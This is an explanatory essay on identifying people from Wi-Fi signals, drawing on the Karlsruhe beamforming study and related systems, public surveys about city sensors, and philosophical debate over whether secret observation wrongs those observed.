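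The researchers deliberately used simple software, a standard recurrent network, to find out what an attacker without expert knowledge could achieve. The network takes in the reports one at a time and updates a running summary of the walk. A normal walk produced only 40 reports on average, each containing 740 numbers. They trained the network on 80% of the walks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times with different splits. With BFI, the network identified the right person in 99.5% of the test walks, compared with the 0.6% expected from guessing.

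With CSI, the same kind of network reached 82.4%. The researchers had expected CSI to do better, since BFI is a compressed version of it and arrives much less often. They suggest that BFI did better because compression removes noise and BFI carries more spatial detail at each instant. An existing method designed for CSI did about as well on their CSI recordings as the simple network did on BFI, so the gap doesn't prove that CSI contains less information about identity. It does mean that BFI takes less skill to exploit.

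When the researchers deleted a large share of the reports, accuracy fell only slightly, so a router that requested reports less often would offer little protection. Accuracy still exceeded 90% when they trained the network on only a fifth of the walks, about eight per person. A network trained only on normal walking recognised people reliably in the other four styles, although less well when they hurried or used the turnstile. In the same test with CSI, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% for the backpack and the crate, and to around 10% for the fast walk and the turnstile.

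With accuracy this high, the network may have learned something other than the person. Each participant's walks were recorded in one visit, so the network could have told people apart by a slow drift in the equipment. To check, the researchers ran the trained network on recordings of the empty room made between participants. If it had learned to recognise visits, its two best guesses should often have included the person who came just before or after. They did so only 2.34% of the time, which is close to chance, so equipment drift is an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out that the network partly recognised the shoes or jacket someone wore that day, and the researchers list long-term robustness as an open question.

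The network failed when it was tested on a receiver position it hadn't been trained on. After training on the position along the path, its accuracy was below 5% on each of the other three. The best result from mismatched positions, just over 25%, came from the two receivers placed one above the other. A person disturbs each path through the room differently, so what the network learns about someone from one position mostly doesn't carry over to another.

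### Can it identify any passer-by?

KIT's press release begins with the claim that anyone who passes a café with a Wi-Fi network "can be identified", and it reports almost 100% accuracy whatever the perspective. Both claims go further than the experiment. The model can only choose among the 161 participants, so it would mistake a stranger for one of them. Its accuracy is independent of perspective only if the training and test recordings come from the same perspective.

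That condition is hard to meet in a café, because the reports come from customers' phones and laptops, which are in different places every day. A device that never moves, such as a smart television or a card terminal, would give a steadier view. The participants also avoided baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels, and nothing else used the test network's radio channel. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the clothing may have inflated the results, although similar outfits may also have made people harder to tell apart.

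A later warning in the press release, that people who *regularly* pass the café could be recognised there again, is closer to the evidence. The experiment is a fair guide to how well the software could tell apart a few dozen known people whom a listener has already recorded beside a fixed device.

### Strangers, new rooms and people who sit still

Bhatia and colleagues tested some conditions that *BFId* did not. Their system, ARGUS, uses CSI and does not need people to walk. They ran it on an existing dataset in which 154 people each spent a minute in each of 17 positions or activities, 14 of them static, in a room of 3 by 4 metres with the devices about a metre away. ARGUS condenses each six seconds of CSI into a small table of statistics, such as averages and the amount of variation at each frequency. It identified the right person from a single six-second window 78.88% of the time. Combining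 the windows from a full minute raised this to 84.85%, and the right person was among the top five candidates 99.26% of the time.

In the six-second tests, 62% of the wrong names ARGUS gave belonged to the participant numbered immediately before or after the right one, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Participants with neighbouring numbers had probably been recorded near each other in time, so ARGUS may be partly recognising the conditions of the session, or some similarity between neighbours in the list. Either way, the 84.85% could be lower if the same people came back on another day.

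To test how ARGUS handles strangers, the researchers retrained it on 123 of the people and treated the other 31 as unknown. They compared its confidence on the two groups using the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a random sample from an enrolled person gets a higher confidence score than a random sample from a stranger. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. ARGUS scored 0.744 or 0.754, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They conclude that it can produce a shortlist but shouldn't make the final identification.

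New rooms were a bigger problem. Bhatia and colleagues tested this on a different set of recordings, in which up to five of six enrolled people were present at once and an answer counted only if the system was right about all six. ARGUS averaged 95% in rooms it had trained in, but only between 14% and 28% when trained in two rooms and tested in a third, because reflections from walls and furniture overwhelmed the differences between people. An operator can recover much of the lost accuracy with labelled recordings from the new room. With 15 recordings of three seconds each, accuracy rose to between 31% and 36%, and with 376 it reached between 82% and 93%. To make those recordings, the enrolled people must be in the new room while somebody notes who is there. An employer can easily arrange this, but an eavesdropper would find it hard.

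### What happens when 2,000 strangers walk past

As with face recognition, most of the people a system matches can be strangers. In an example with assumed rates, a system has enrolled 20 people, and one day all of them walk past it, along with 2,000 strangers. It accepts 90% of the enrolled people, or 18, and gives 85% of those the right name. It also wrongly accepts 10% of the strangers, or 200, and gives each of them the name of an enrolled person.

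| | Walk past | Accepted | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled people | 20 | 18 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Strangers | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 2,020 | 218 | 15.3 | 202.7 |

About 15 of the 218 names the system gives are right, or 7%, although it would score 85% in a closed-set test, which includes no strangers. For half of the names to be right, it could name no more than about 13 of the 2,000 strangers, or 0.6%.

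An assumed false-acceptance rate of 10% is also optimistic. ARGUS achieved an AUROC of about 0.75. If the confidence scores of enrolled people and strangers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 90% of enrolled people at that AUROC would also accept about 63% of strangers, and little more than 1% of the names would be right.

Accuracy depends as much on the setting as on the software. In an office corridor used by the same 20 enrolled people and only 20 visitors, the system with the 10% rate would wrongly accept two visitors as enrolled, and about 77% of its names would be right. Radio identification is therefore a more realistic threat to people in homes and workplaces, where the same few people come and go, than to people in a street crowd.

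### What carries over to a new room

Some kinds of Wi-Fi sensing still work quite well in a new room. Zhang and colleagues' system, BeamLens, uses BFI to classify what a person is doing, estimate the positions of their joints and draw their silhouette. They tested it on eight people and twelve activities, such as squatting, jumping and walking, in two laboratories and a corridor. When they trained it on all three places, it identified the activity correctly about 90% of the time. When they trained it on two of the places and tested it in the third, accuracy was between 86.6% and 87.8%.

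The pose estimates also transferred to an unseen room, where their average error of 8.6 cm per joint grew by about half a centimetre. A program that ignored the radio signal and always gave the average pose would have been off by 12.9 cm. The silhouettes overlapped the true outline by 70.6%, but a program that always drew the same average shape scored 65.6%, so most of that score comes from people having similar outlines.

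BeamLens transfers to new rooms because it removes the room's effect on the signal. Before each session, the researchers recorded several seconds of BFI with nobody present and subtracted it from the session's data. They also set the antennas of two routers at particular spacings, with one row horizontal and the other vertical. An eavesdropper in a café could not record the room empty or rearrange the routers' antennas.

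The three tasks did not include identifying people, and success at them is poor evidence that identification would transfer. Zhang and colleagues say the system works well on unfamiliar people because it captures how bodies move in general, rather than one person's shape or habits. An identification system needs those individual details, which BeamLens benefits from ignoring. In a new room, sensing may therefore reveal that a person is at home, sitting down or pacing about much more reliably than it reveals who she is.

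### From laboratories to ordinary routers

The first products handle the easier tasks. Systems that detect people or recognise gestures indoors are already in practical use, according to *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025), an overview of the field. They suit homes because the router stays in one place and the software only has to detect movement.

Makers of such products have lacked a common method of measurement. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Wi-Fi standards, has now supplied one in its 802.11bf amendment. The IEEE 802.11bf Task Group, which drafted the amendment, defines Wi-Fi sensing as using Wi-Fi devices to take measurements that may help estimate features of objects in an area. The amendment covers licence-exempt frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (IEEE, 2025). The higher range includes 60 GHz, where breathing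 produces large changes in phase. Before publication, IEEE listed home security, heating and lighting control, and care for older people among the expected uses.

The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks* page gives 26 September 2025 as the standard's publication date, so it was already out when KIT's press release of 8 October 2025 called it "forthcoming". Devices that follow 802.11bf can take measurements from ordinary traffic or from packets sent for the purpose. *SoK* (2025), a security review of Wi-Fi biometrics, explains that the standard turns CSI from data that researchers had to extract with unofficial tools into data that different manufacturers' devices can share. This should make gait and palm recognition more repeatable across devices, and would remove one obstacle keeping identification in the laboratory. The review leaves privacy for future work.

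Sources disagree about how much protection the standard provides. Todt and colleagues wrote that the IEEE was planning it "without any privacy protections", while *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026) credits it with randomised device addresses and secure session keys. Both features mainly protect people whose devices take part. A random address hides whose phone is transmitting, and may make it harder for an eavesdropper to link the owner's walk to the phone. It does not help someone who left her phone at home, because her body disturbs the signal whatever address nearby phones use. Session keys can keep outsiders from reading the measurements that devices exchange, but an eavesdropper can still take measurements directly from the sensing signals, as *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) pointed out while the standard was in draft.

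Mobile phone networks may be the next to gain sensing. Integrated sensing and communication (ISAC) uses one network both to carry data and to act as a radar, and engineers plan to build it into 6G. 5G-Advanced, the later releases of 5G, already has sensing requirements. A base station or phone transmits a signal into a target area, and a receiver in the same place or elsewhere picks up the reflections. The network processes the data and passes the results to whoever requested them. The results can include an object's distance, speed, path, size, shape and material.

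*Integrated Sensing and Communication* gives several reasons why mobile networks could sense more than Wi-Fi, particularly outdoors, where Wi-Fi's range is short. Base stations have larger groups of antennas, which distinguish directions more finely, and some use high frequencies with wide channels, which distinguish distances more finely. Their closely synchronised clocks avoid much of the drift that corrupts phase measurements between a router and a laptop.

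## Do people know what these sensors can reveal, and does showing them help?

Most people know that a video camera can identify them, but few know that thermal cameras, lidar and radar can too. Showing people the data corrects some mistaken beliefs and strengthens others. A person in range of a sensor may not notice it, may notice it but misunderstand what it can reveal, or may understand it and still have no way to refuse.

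### A station gate with six sensors

In 2026 Todt and colleagues published a study of what people know about city sensors, which they describe as the first to compare several kinds together. Three of the five researchers had also run the Karlsruhe Wi-Fi experiment. The team built a mock station gate with a turnstile and mounted six devices on its columns: a video camera, a thermal camera, a depth camera (which measures the distance to each point in the scene), a lidar scanner, a radar and a Wi-Fi router. In November 2024, 172 people answered a questionnaire, walked through the gate and answered many of the same questions again. The researchers pointed out and named every sensor for all participants. Half, chosen at random, also saw live pictures of the data.

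The first question was which devices collect information about people in a city's public spaces. Nearly everyone named cameras or other detectors, and 71 people named Wi-Fi. Only 18 named thermal cameras, 8 named lidar, 6 named radar, and nobody named depth cameras. Even these numbers may be too high, because the consent form had already listed all six sensors.

Participants then ticked what they thought each sensor could reveal about a person. The table compares their beliefs with published research. "Yes" means researchers have demonstrated the inference, and "probably" means the evidence is indirect. The last column gives the share of participants who were at least slightly concerned about each sensor before they walked through the gate.

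| Sensor | Identity | Age and gender | Ethnic origin | What most participants believed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reveals identity and most other traits | 78.5% |
| Thermal camera | Yes | Probably | Probably | Reveals age and gender, but not identity | 60.5% |
| Wi-Fi | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Reveals identity (71% agreed), but little else | 57.0% |
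| Depth camera | Yes | Probably | Probably | Reveals age and gender, but not identity | 54.7% |
| Lidar | Yes | Probably | Probably | Reveals little, and not identity | 42.5% |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Reveals little, and not identity | 37.8% |

The "probably" entries depend on silhouettes. Software can estimate age, gender and ethnicity from a silhouette in ordinary video, and it can extract silhouettes from thermal, depth and lidar data, so it should be able to make the same estimates from those data. Of these four sources, only video shows hair colour.

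A "yes" can also rest on quite weak evidence. None of the reviewed radar studies tested more than 95 people, far fewer than pass through a station. Participants were therefore right to worry less about radar than about video, but wrong to think that radar couldn't identify anyone. Of the 82 who had no concerns about radar, 19 gave this as a reason and 26 said that it collects little personal data.

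Some people were unconcerned for reasons unrelated to the technology. One participant, whose remark "The city isn't uploading me to TikTok" gave the paper its title, expected the authorities to look at video only when something relevant had happened. Others trusted the government agencies that collect the footage, or thought that cameras reduce crime. Whether or not they are right about the authorities, learning more about what the sensors can do may not change their minds.

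### The right answer about Wi-Fi for the wrong reason

Although 71% of participants correctly believed that Wi-Fi could identify people, their explanations suggest that most were thinking of connecting to a public network and worrying about what its operator, or a hacker, could learn from their phones. Of the 98 people who were concerned about Wi-Fi, 17 mentioned hacked devices, 11 mentioned records of what they do online, and a few feared for their passwords or bank details. Among the 67 who weren't concerned, 14 pointed out that using public Wi-Fi is voluntary.

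This misunderstanding leads people to take the wrong precautions. Someone who thinks that Wi-Fi can identify only its users will stay off the café's network or, as one participant did, connect through a VPN, which encrypts internet traffic. Neither precaution stops her body from disturbing the radio waves as she walks past.

The questionnaire may have encouraged the mistake. It described Wi-Fi only as a set of standards for wireless data transmission and didn't mention that a router's signals can be used to sense bodies, so it was reasonable to answer as if the question were about internet access. The answers show that sensing doesn't come to mind when people hear "Wi-Fi", but not that they would reject the idea if somebody explained it.

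### What the pictures changed

The researchers kept the pictures simple because they expected a city to choose the cheapest display. The screen showed the video unaltered and the thermal and depth images straight from the cameras, with added colour. For lidar and radar, it showed a cloud of points coloured by distance. There was no Wi-Fi picture, because Wi-Fi measurements have no obvious visual form.

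The next table shows average concern before and after the walk, on a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned). An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Sensor | Walked through the gate only | Also saw the data |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 2.66 to 2.97* | 2.54 to 2.86* |
| Thermal camera | 2.04 to 2.22* | 2.11 to 2.50* |
| Depth camera | 1.95 to 2.06 | 1.97 to 2.21 |
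| Lidar | 1.93 to 2.02 | 1.95 to 1.92 |
| Radar | 1.87 to 1.93 | 1.65 to 1.33* |
| Wi-Fi | 2.45 to 2.61 | no picture |

Seeing the data made people less concerned about radar, although radar can identify them. Radar was the only sensor for which the change in concern differed significantly between the two groups, so the picture itself probably caused the drop.

The rise in concern about thermal cameras is harder to attribute to the picture. Concern rose more among people who saw it, but it also rose among those who only walked past the named sensors, and the difference between the groups could be chance. Seeing the picture did make people more likely to think that a thermal camera can identify someone, and this belief increased significantly more among them than among those who only walked past.

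People's beliefs about radar became less accurate after they saw the points on the screen. Fewer people thought that radar could reveal gender or age, though it can reveal both. Participants also became surer of how concerned they were about radar, with the share who didn't know falling from 11.6% to 2.3%. Todt and colleagues say the pictures led to "more calibrated" responses overall. That is fair for thermal cameras but hard to accept for radar, and elsewhere in the paper they describe an "interpretation gap" for unfamiliar sensors.

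The gap probably arises because people judge a picture by what they could do with it themselves. A thermal image looks like a person. Of the 47 people who saw the data and changed their level of concern about thermal cameras, 24 said the camera recorded more than they had expected, and eight compared it to a video camera. A radar image is a scatter of dots in which hardly anyone could recognise a friend, and 12 of the 28 who changed their minds about radar after seeing the data said it recorded less than they had expected. But software can recognise people without a recognisable picture, as it did from lists of angles in the Karlsruhe experiment.

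The radar measured each point's position and speed, but the display showed only position. Most radar systems that identify people rely on the speeds of the torso and limbs, so viewers never saw the most revealing part of the data. A display that included speed might have reassured them less, although they would still have needed to know that the movement of a swinging foot can identify someone.

These effects are modest. Concern about radar started below "slightly concerned" and fell by about a third of a point, and for each sensor between 62% and 76% of participants didn't change their answer. The participants were also an unusual group, with an average age of 23, nobody over 34, and 78% with a background in IT. They lived in Germany, where privacy law is strict, and a few cited the law as a reason not to worry. The researchers suspect that misconceptions are more common in the general public.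 Concern about radar seemed to fall further among people without an IT background who saw the pictures, but there were at most 13 of them. Everyone answered the second questionnaire on the same visit, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts. It also can't show how people would react to a picture of Wi-Fi data, though a screen full of angles presumably wouldn't alarm them.

### Showing the data or naming the conclusions

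If raw data can falsely reassure people, it may be better to tell them what software can conclude from it. *Understanding factors behind IoT privacy* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in an online survey of 162 adults in the US. Participants rated how comfortable they would be with a device in their bedroom after seeing a photograph of it, again after seeing a sample of its data, and a third time after reading a list of what could be inferred from the data. For the radar, the list included posture, breathing rate and whether people in the room were praying, smoking or hugging.

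After seeing the photograph, 124 people were uncomfortable with the camera, and the number rose to 141 after they saw a sample image it might record, of two people asleep. The data and the inferences influenced people about equally for cameras, but the inferences mattered most for radio sensors, whose data people can't interpret. This fits the result at the station gate, where viewers could tell little from a cloud of dots. But Singh and colleagues measured comfort, and a list of intimate activities could make people uncomfortable whether or not they understood how reliably a radar detects them.

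In *You Know Too Much*, Sahoo, Miazi and colleagues used videos to show people what can be inferred from thermal images. They interviewed 70 people about thermal cameras in 2019, and 37 of them first watched short films made with a thermal camera that clips onto a phone. In one film, a student's warm forehead reveals stress during an exam. In another, heat left on a diary shows that somebody has been reading it. The films also covered benefits, such as finding a lost kitten behind a bush.

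All 37 people who had watched the films raised the privacy of their thoughts or emotions, compared with fewer than nine of the 33 who hadn't. Most people in both groups mentioned worries about the home, so that concern didn't depend on seeing the films. One person who hadn't seen them reasoned that "if the light is off, this maybe means somebody wants some privacy", correctly recognising that darkness gives no privacy from a thermal camera.

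The films clearly gave people a new worry, but the difference between the groups is weaker evidence of understanding, because the interviewers had more or less supplied the answer. The best evidence of understanding is that some participants questioned the inference itself, pointing out that a person's stress might have a different cause from the one the observer assumes. An explanation that names an inference without giving its error rate can lead people to overestimate the sensor, much as the dots led them to underestimate it.

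People can also overestimate a sensor even when no one has explained it to them. After walking through the station gate, one participant thought lidar could show hair colour, though there is no evidence that it can. Another had feared from the start that radar's radiation might damage their health.

Windl and colleagues interviewed 14 people about radio sensing, who expressed nuanced concerns as they learned more about it. The researchers then described situations to 510 people in a survey. People mostly preferred radio sensors to cameras in private places, but they preferred cameras where security was at stake and when they considered radio sensing from a neighbour's perspective. The preference from the neighbour's perspective makes sense because a radio sensor may work through a shared wall and a camera doesn't. Protective measures could reduce people's concerns, but no single measure was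 best in every situation.

Windl (2025), in *Human-Centered Privacy in Intelligent Environments*, argues that presenting radio sensors as the private alternative to cameras can mislead, because they can infer the same things as cameras and sometimes more, and because they work through most obstacles, so people don't realise they are there. The argument holds for the kinds of inference that are possible, but less well for reliability, since identification by radio usually fails in a new room and works poorly on strangers. A fully informed person could therefore still prefer a radio sensor to a camera in the bedroom. But calling the sensor "private" hides the fact that people may be within its range while out of view.

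### Lights and signs

An explanation helps only the people who notice it. In 2014, *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, by Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, tested a familiar warning, the small light beside a laptop's webcam, with 98 people who believed the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. The webcam and its blue light came on for ten seconds while they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, and again while they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop.

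The researchers then asked whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam, and for the paper task nobody did. When participants could choose from a list of events, the figures rose to 45% and 5%. Guessing might explain some of that rise, but the webcam recordings support the higher figures. Among participants with usable recordings, 49% looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task.

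Many of those who noticed the light may not have known what it meant. Of the 44 who said that a light had come on during the computer task, 20 didn't also say that the webcam had recorded them. (Some may have overlooked the instruction that they could tick more than one answer.)

In a second experiment, with 81 people, the researchers added a large red camera symbol that flashed across the screen. During the computer task, 93% noticed it, against 41% of a comparison group who had only the light. During the paper task, the figures were 59% and 5%. But the symbol did not improve people's understanding. Only 25% of those shown it said that the webcam had recorded them during the computer task, compared with 38% of those who had only the light, a difference that could be due to chance. Several people remembered red arrows or shapes.

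The experiments are more than ten years old, and people may have become more familiar with such symbols since. But the test conditions were otherwise favorable, since the light was within arm's reach, faced the person, and belonged to a device that everybody knows has a camera. A light on a pole above a crowd would probably work less well. There is no common convention for what a light on a radar means, and a light that shows only that a sensor is on leaves people to guess what software does with the measurements.

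Signs can give more detail, but people have to stop and read them. Long Beach, California, tried privacy labels with QR codes that link to information about the city's data practices. In March 2024, 77 residents tested them on organised walks, with a group discussion before and after, according to *Deployment and Testing of a Digital Rights Platform*. The residents valued the information highly, but the researchers concluded that it was unrealistic to expect people to read the labels and scan the codes routinely. A sign can still be worth putting up, because one of the few people who read it may ask questions that others don't, but it is weak evidence that any particular passer-by knew about the sensor.

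Todt and colleagues recommend that city sensors should at least be clearly visible. Their results partly support this, since participants who only walked through the gate, without seeing any data, became more likely to believe that thermal and depth cameras can identify people. But a researcher stood beside them and pointed out each sensor by name, which doesn't happen on a city street.

### Knowing about a sensor and having no choice

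Someone who notices a sensor and understands it may still be unable to avoid it. Bystanders, people who may be recorded by a device that someone else owns and controls, are usually in this position, even in a private home. A guest who distrusts a smart speaker, for example, can hardly unplug it without asking the owner.

Windl and a co-author showed 170 people videos of ten devices and asked how they would feel as bystanders to each one. People found smart-home devices significantly more worrying than phones, watches and laptops, although the two groups have similar capabilities. They also worried less about the kinds of device they owned. Familiarity can therefore lower concern even when a device can record just as much, which may be one reason routers attract so little attention. At the station gate, 27 of the 67 people who were unconcerned about Wi-Fi said it was normal or that they were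 used to it.

Low concern can also reflect resignation. Of the 36 participants who had no concerns about video cameras, 13 said they were used to them and one said the cameras were unavoidable. An operator who cites such figures as proof of public approval would be counting some resigned people as supporters.

Windl suggests telling bystanders about smart devices before they reach the more private parts of a building, ideally at the entrance. This works at a friend's front door, where the visitor can go home or ask the friend to switch off the speaker. A commuter who reads the same notice at a station gate can't easily turn back, because they need to catch a train.

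People who can't refuse sensing individually have sometimes refused it together. Sahoo and colleagues recount that officials in Boston photographed houses with thermal cameras from the air and the street in the winter of 2011 to find heat leaks, and analysed 20,000 images a day. When the city planned to involve residents, many objected that the images could reveal their movements and behaviour indoors. Boston suspended the programme until it had written a privacy policy. In 2020 San Diego's mayor ordered the city's "smart streetlights" switched off until the city had a surveillance ordinance. Todt and colleagues cite this case as a backlash against a lack of transparency.

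## Is it wrong to observe someone who never finds out?

Residents of Boston and San Diego could object to their cities' sensors because they had found out about them. Someone who never finds out can't object, but it isn't obvious that she has anything to object to. If nobody ever uses what a sensor recorded about her, her life goes exactly as it would have without the sensor.

### The case that it does no wrong

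Gerald Foos, an American motel owner, secretly watched guests in their rooms. He repeatedly called this "harmless" because the guests knew nothing about it, according to Boonin (2017), a philosopher who disputes that excuse.

Ignorance alone doesn't prevent harm. If a thief takes £20 from a woman's bank account, she is £20 poorer even if she never reads her statements. A defender of secret observation therefore has to assume that the observer never acts on the information and never passes it on. The argument then runs like this:

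1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off.
2. People are worse off only if their experience gets worse or they lose something of value, such as money, health or opportunities.
3. Observation that the subject never discovers, and that nobody acts on or passes on, does neither.
4. So it does not wrong the subject.

Richard Posner, an American judge, gives a similar case in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008). Someone secretly takes nude photographs of a woman, and a stranger in a remote country sees them before they are destroyed. Posner thinks this does her no practical harm. Learning about it might distress her, and Posner counts that distress as a harm, but the discovery causes it.

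Few real observers can guarantee what step 3 assumes. Foos's secret came out when the journalist Gay Talese wrote about it. Recordings leak, companies change hands, and Tunick (2009), in *Privacy in Public Places*, adds that future legislators may lift the restrictions on data governments already hold. Anyone who secretly records people exposes them to these risks, much as a drunk driver endangers others even when there is no accident. This is a good reason to object to most secret sensing, but not to the perfect case, in which nothing ever comes out.

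Step 1 is open to a different objection. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines an intruder who enters your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, and he brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet. You are no worse off and you never find out. Ripstein holds that the intruder still wrongs you, because you are entitled to decide who uses your home and he has made that decision for you. If a defender of step 1 replies that the intrusion is itself a harm, then "harm" no longer means being worse off, and the argument can't show that secret observation is harmless.

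The nap example shows that an act can wrong someone without harming them, but it doesn't show that secret observation does. The intruder uses something that belongs to you, whereas someone who points a thermal camera at your home from the pavement doesn't enter it, and the Wi-Fi eavesdropper only receives signals that other people's devices broadcast anyway. To extend Ripstein's argument to these cases, we would have to show that people also have a right to decide who may learn certain things about them, even in a public street where anyone can look at them.

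### Mrs Aremac at her window

The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts that people have a right to privacy against street cameras. His 2007 article describes Mrs Aremac ("camera" spelled backwards), an old woman who can no longer walk outside and spends her days watching the street from her third-floor window. Nobody thinks she violates the privacy of the people below, so Ryberg asks why a camera at the same window would. He argues that if cameras help to prevent crime, any moral difference must lie in how the watching is done, and modern cameras, which can zoom and follow unusual behaviour, watch much as she does.

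Ryberg applies the same reasoning to secrecy. People in the street can't see Mrs Aremac behind her window. If she still does nothing wrong by watching them, a camera doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy merely by being hidden. Ryberg accepts that people have legitimate interests in privacy in public places and that CCTV can be wrong for other reasons.

Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, replies that Ryberg ignores who is watching and why. Mrs Aremac watches because she can no longer take part in the life of the street, and what she sees has no effect on anyone, whereas the police install cameras in order to act on what they record. Authorisation also matters to privacy, since reading a diary violates its owner's privacy only if the owner hasn't invited you to read it. A government needs a justification for watching a street that an old woman doesn't, because it has powers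 and duties that she lacks. For the same reason, Lever rejects the comparison between individuals and governments when it comes to secrecy. Citizens should be able to vote in secret, but their representatives generally shouldn't.

Lever also argues that Mrs Aremac daydreams as she watches, while a camera has no such lapses. This makes the camera more like a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window but takes in more. Lever concludes only that Ryberg hasn't shown CCTV to be compatible with a right to privacy, not that it always violates one. According to Tunick, Ryberg answered that other safeguards against official misconduct are enough, and preferred to rely on them rather than hamper the police.

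Lever's best point is about governments, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with the eavesdropper outside the café, who has no more authority than Mrs Aremac. A better explanation is that the eavesdropper learns things that people in the street don't expect anyone to learn. The sociologist Gary Marx proposes a rule of this kind in *An Ethics For The New Surveillance* (1998). He says people generally assume that others may openly take in what they can naturally see or hear, but that tools which extend the senses require notice or permission. Mrs Aremac needs no such tool, and everyone knows they can be seen from a window, but hardly anyone knows that a router can reveal who walked past.

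Tunick reaches a similar result by asking what a person could find out by accident. We can reasonably expect information to stay private if only a snoop could obtain it, but not if a neighbour could stumble on it. In Tunick's example, an old lady watches a young couple picnic in a park for hours because it warms her heart. She isn't a snoop, but she would become one if she followed them home to learn who they were. On this test, a pulse measured from ordinary video is clearly private, because nobody reads a stranger's heart rate by accident. Gait is less clear. Anyone can see a woman walk past on Tuesday, but only a tireless observer could establish that she also walked past on 14 other days. Lundgren argues in *Extending Actions Temporally Can Violate a Right to Privacy* that continuing to observe someone can turn permissible observation into a violation, which would explain why a glance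 at the street differs from a month-long record of it even when each moment is public.

### Benn's argument from deception

These tests show which observations people don't expect, but not why it is wrong to take advantage of that. Stanley Benn offered an explanation in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971). Benn objected to covert observation because it "deliberately deceives a person about his world" and so thwarts an attempt to choose rationally. The argument can be set out in five premises:

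1. When people decide how to act, they rely on beliefs about their situation, including whether anyone is observing them.
2. A secret observer makes that belief false and conceals this from them.
3. The observer does so for reasons that the subject doesn't share.
4. To mislead people deliberately about the conditions in which they choose, for reasons they don't share, is to fail to respect them as people who make their own choices.
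5. Such a failure of respect wrongs them, whether or not it leaves them worse off.

It follows that secretly observing people wrongs them. None of the premises is about harm, so Foos's excuse doesn't answer the argument. Suppose a woman tells a colleague on a park bench that she is looking for another job, while their employer listens through a long-range microphone and never acts on what he hears. She meant to tell only her colleague, but she told her employer too, and she would have kept quiet if she had known he was listening.

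Sceptics about privacy sometimes argue that if knowing everything about people violated their privacy, an all-knowing God would wrong everyone. On Benn's view, believers have no complaint, because they know that God is watching and can act accordingly.

The second premise is the hardest to defend, because not every unnoticed observer conceals anything. Mrs Aremac conceals nothing by sitting in her armchair. If a stranger records the café router's traffic, the café's owner doesn't deceive anyone. A city that mounts a radar in full view is a borderline case. Todt and colleagues found that most people wrongly believe radar can't identify anyone. A city that knows this and benefits from their mistake is close to deceiving them, but one that shares the mistake isn't. Benn's argument therefore condemns exploiting people's ignorance more clearly than it condemns observing people who merely fail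 to notice.

It is also unclear whose choice the observer defeats when the subject would have acted the same way anyway. A woman who walks to work past a hidden sensor would probably have taken the same route had she known about it. Benn can reply that the observer had no right to assume this and kept the decision from her. This reply is plausible, but the wrong still seems smaller than in the conversation on the bench. Secrecy can also be justified, since a detective who follows a kidnapper misleads the kidnapper for good reason. Benn's argument requires the observer to have such a reason.

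### A sensor that nobody consults

Suppose a station hides a radar in a corridor to record how everyone walks. The data is overwritten after 30 days, and nobody looks at it before then. On the harm-based argument, the station did nothing wrong except create a risk of harm that never occurred.

Benn's first premise still holds here, since people believe the corridor keeps no record of how they walk, and some of them might care. The second premise needs adjusting, because nobody is actually watching them, although they are mistaken in thinking that nobody could find out how they walked. The station has misled them about a risk, so the wrong is weaker, and how much weaker depends on how easily somebody could open the recordings. If the station had encrypted the recordings and destroyed the key, nobody could ever have read them, and people would be deceived about almost nothing. A clear notice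 would have removed the deception, although people could still object to the recording on other grounds.

A separate dispute is whether the people in the corridor have lost any *privacy*. On control accounts, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can access information about them, while on access accounts they lose it only when someone actually accesses that information. Kevin Macnish defends the access view with the example of a diary left in a café. Its owner returns to find it on a stranger's table and is relieved to learn that the stranger hasn't opened it. The owner had lost control of the diary for a while, but not their privacy. In an abstract on his Routledge author profile, Macnish rejects the control account but still regards mass data collection by intelligence agencies as a problem.

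*Privacy*, a chapter of a British report on surveillance powers, supports the other side. If the state collects a message in bulk and never reads it, the state may still gain control simply because it could read it. *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2021) defends a version of the control account based on "negative control", roughly the ability to stop others who try to get at the information. People in the corridor lack this ability because they don't know there is anything to stop.

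On the access account, a station that deletes the data unread has prevented any loss of privacy. On the control account, the station caused the loss when it made the recording, and deletion only limits it. Both accounts need an extra rule for software. If a program compares every walk with a gallery of wanted people and discards those that don't match, no human has seen the discarded walks, but the program has examined them and could have raised an alarm about any of them. If a false match led the police to stop them, most passers-by would care little that no human was involved in the matching.

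### The panopticon and its inverse

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, Bentham planned a circular prison with cells along the outer wall and a supervisor's tower in the middle. Windows on both sides of each cell let the supervisor see in, and louvres kept the prisoners from seeing the supervisor. Bentham expected the prisoners to discipline themselves because they could not tell when they were being watched. Michel Foucault later used the design as a model for how modern institutions exercise power. Reiman applied it to road technology in *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995), and Showler (2024) asks whether it is still a useful model for the online world.

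Prisoners in a panopticon would restrain themselves even if the tower were empty, as long as they believed that someone might be in it. In the Karlsruhe researchers' "inverse panopticon", people act freely because they wrongly believe that no one is watching.

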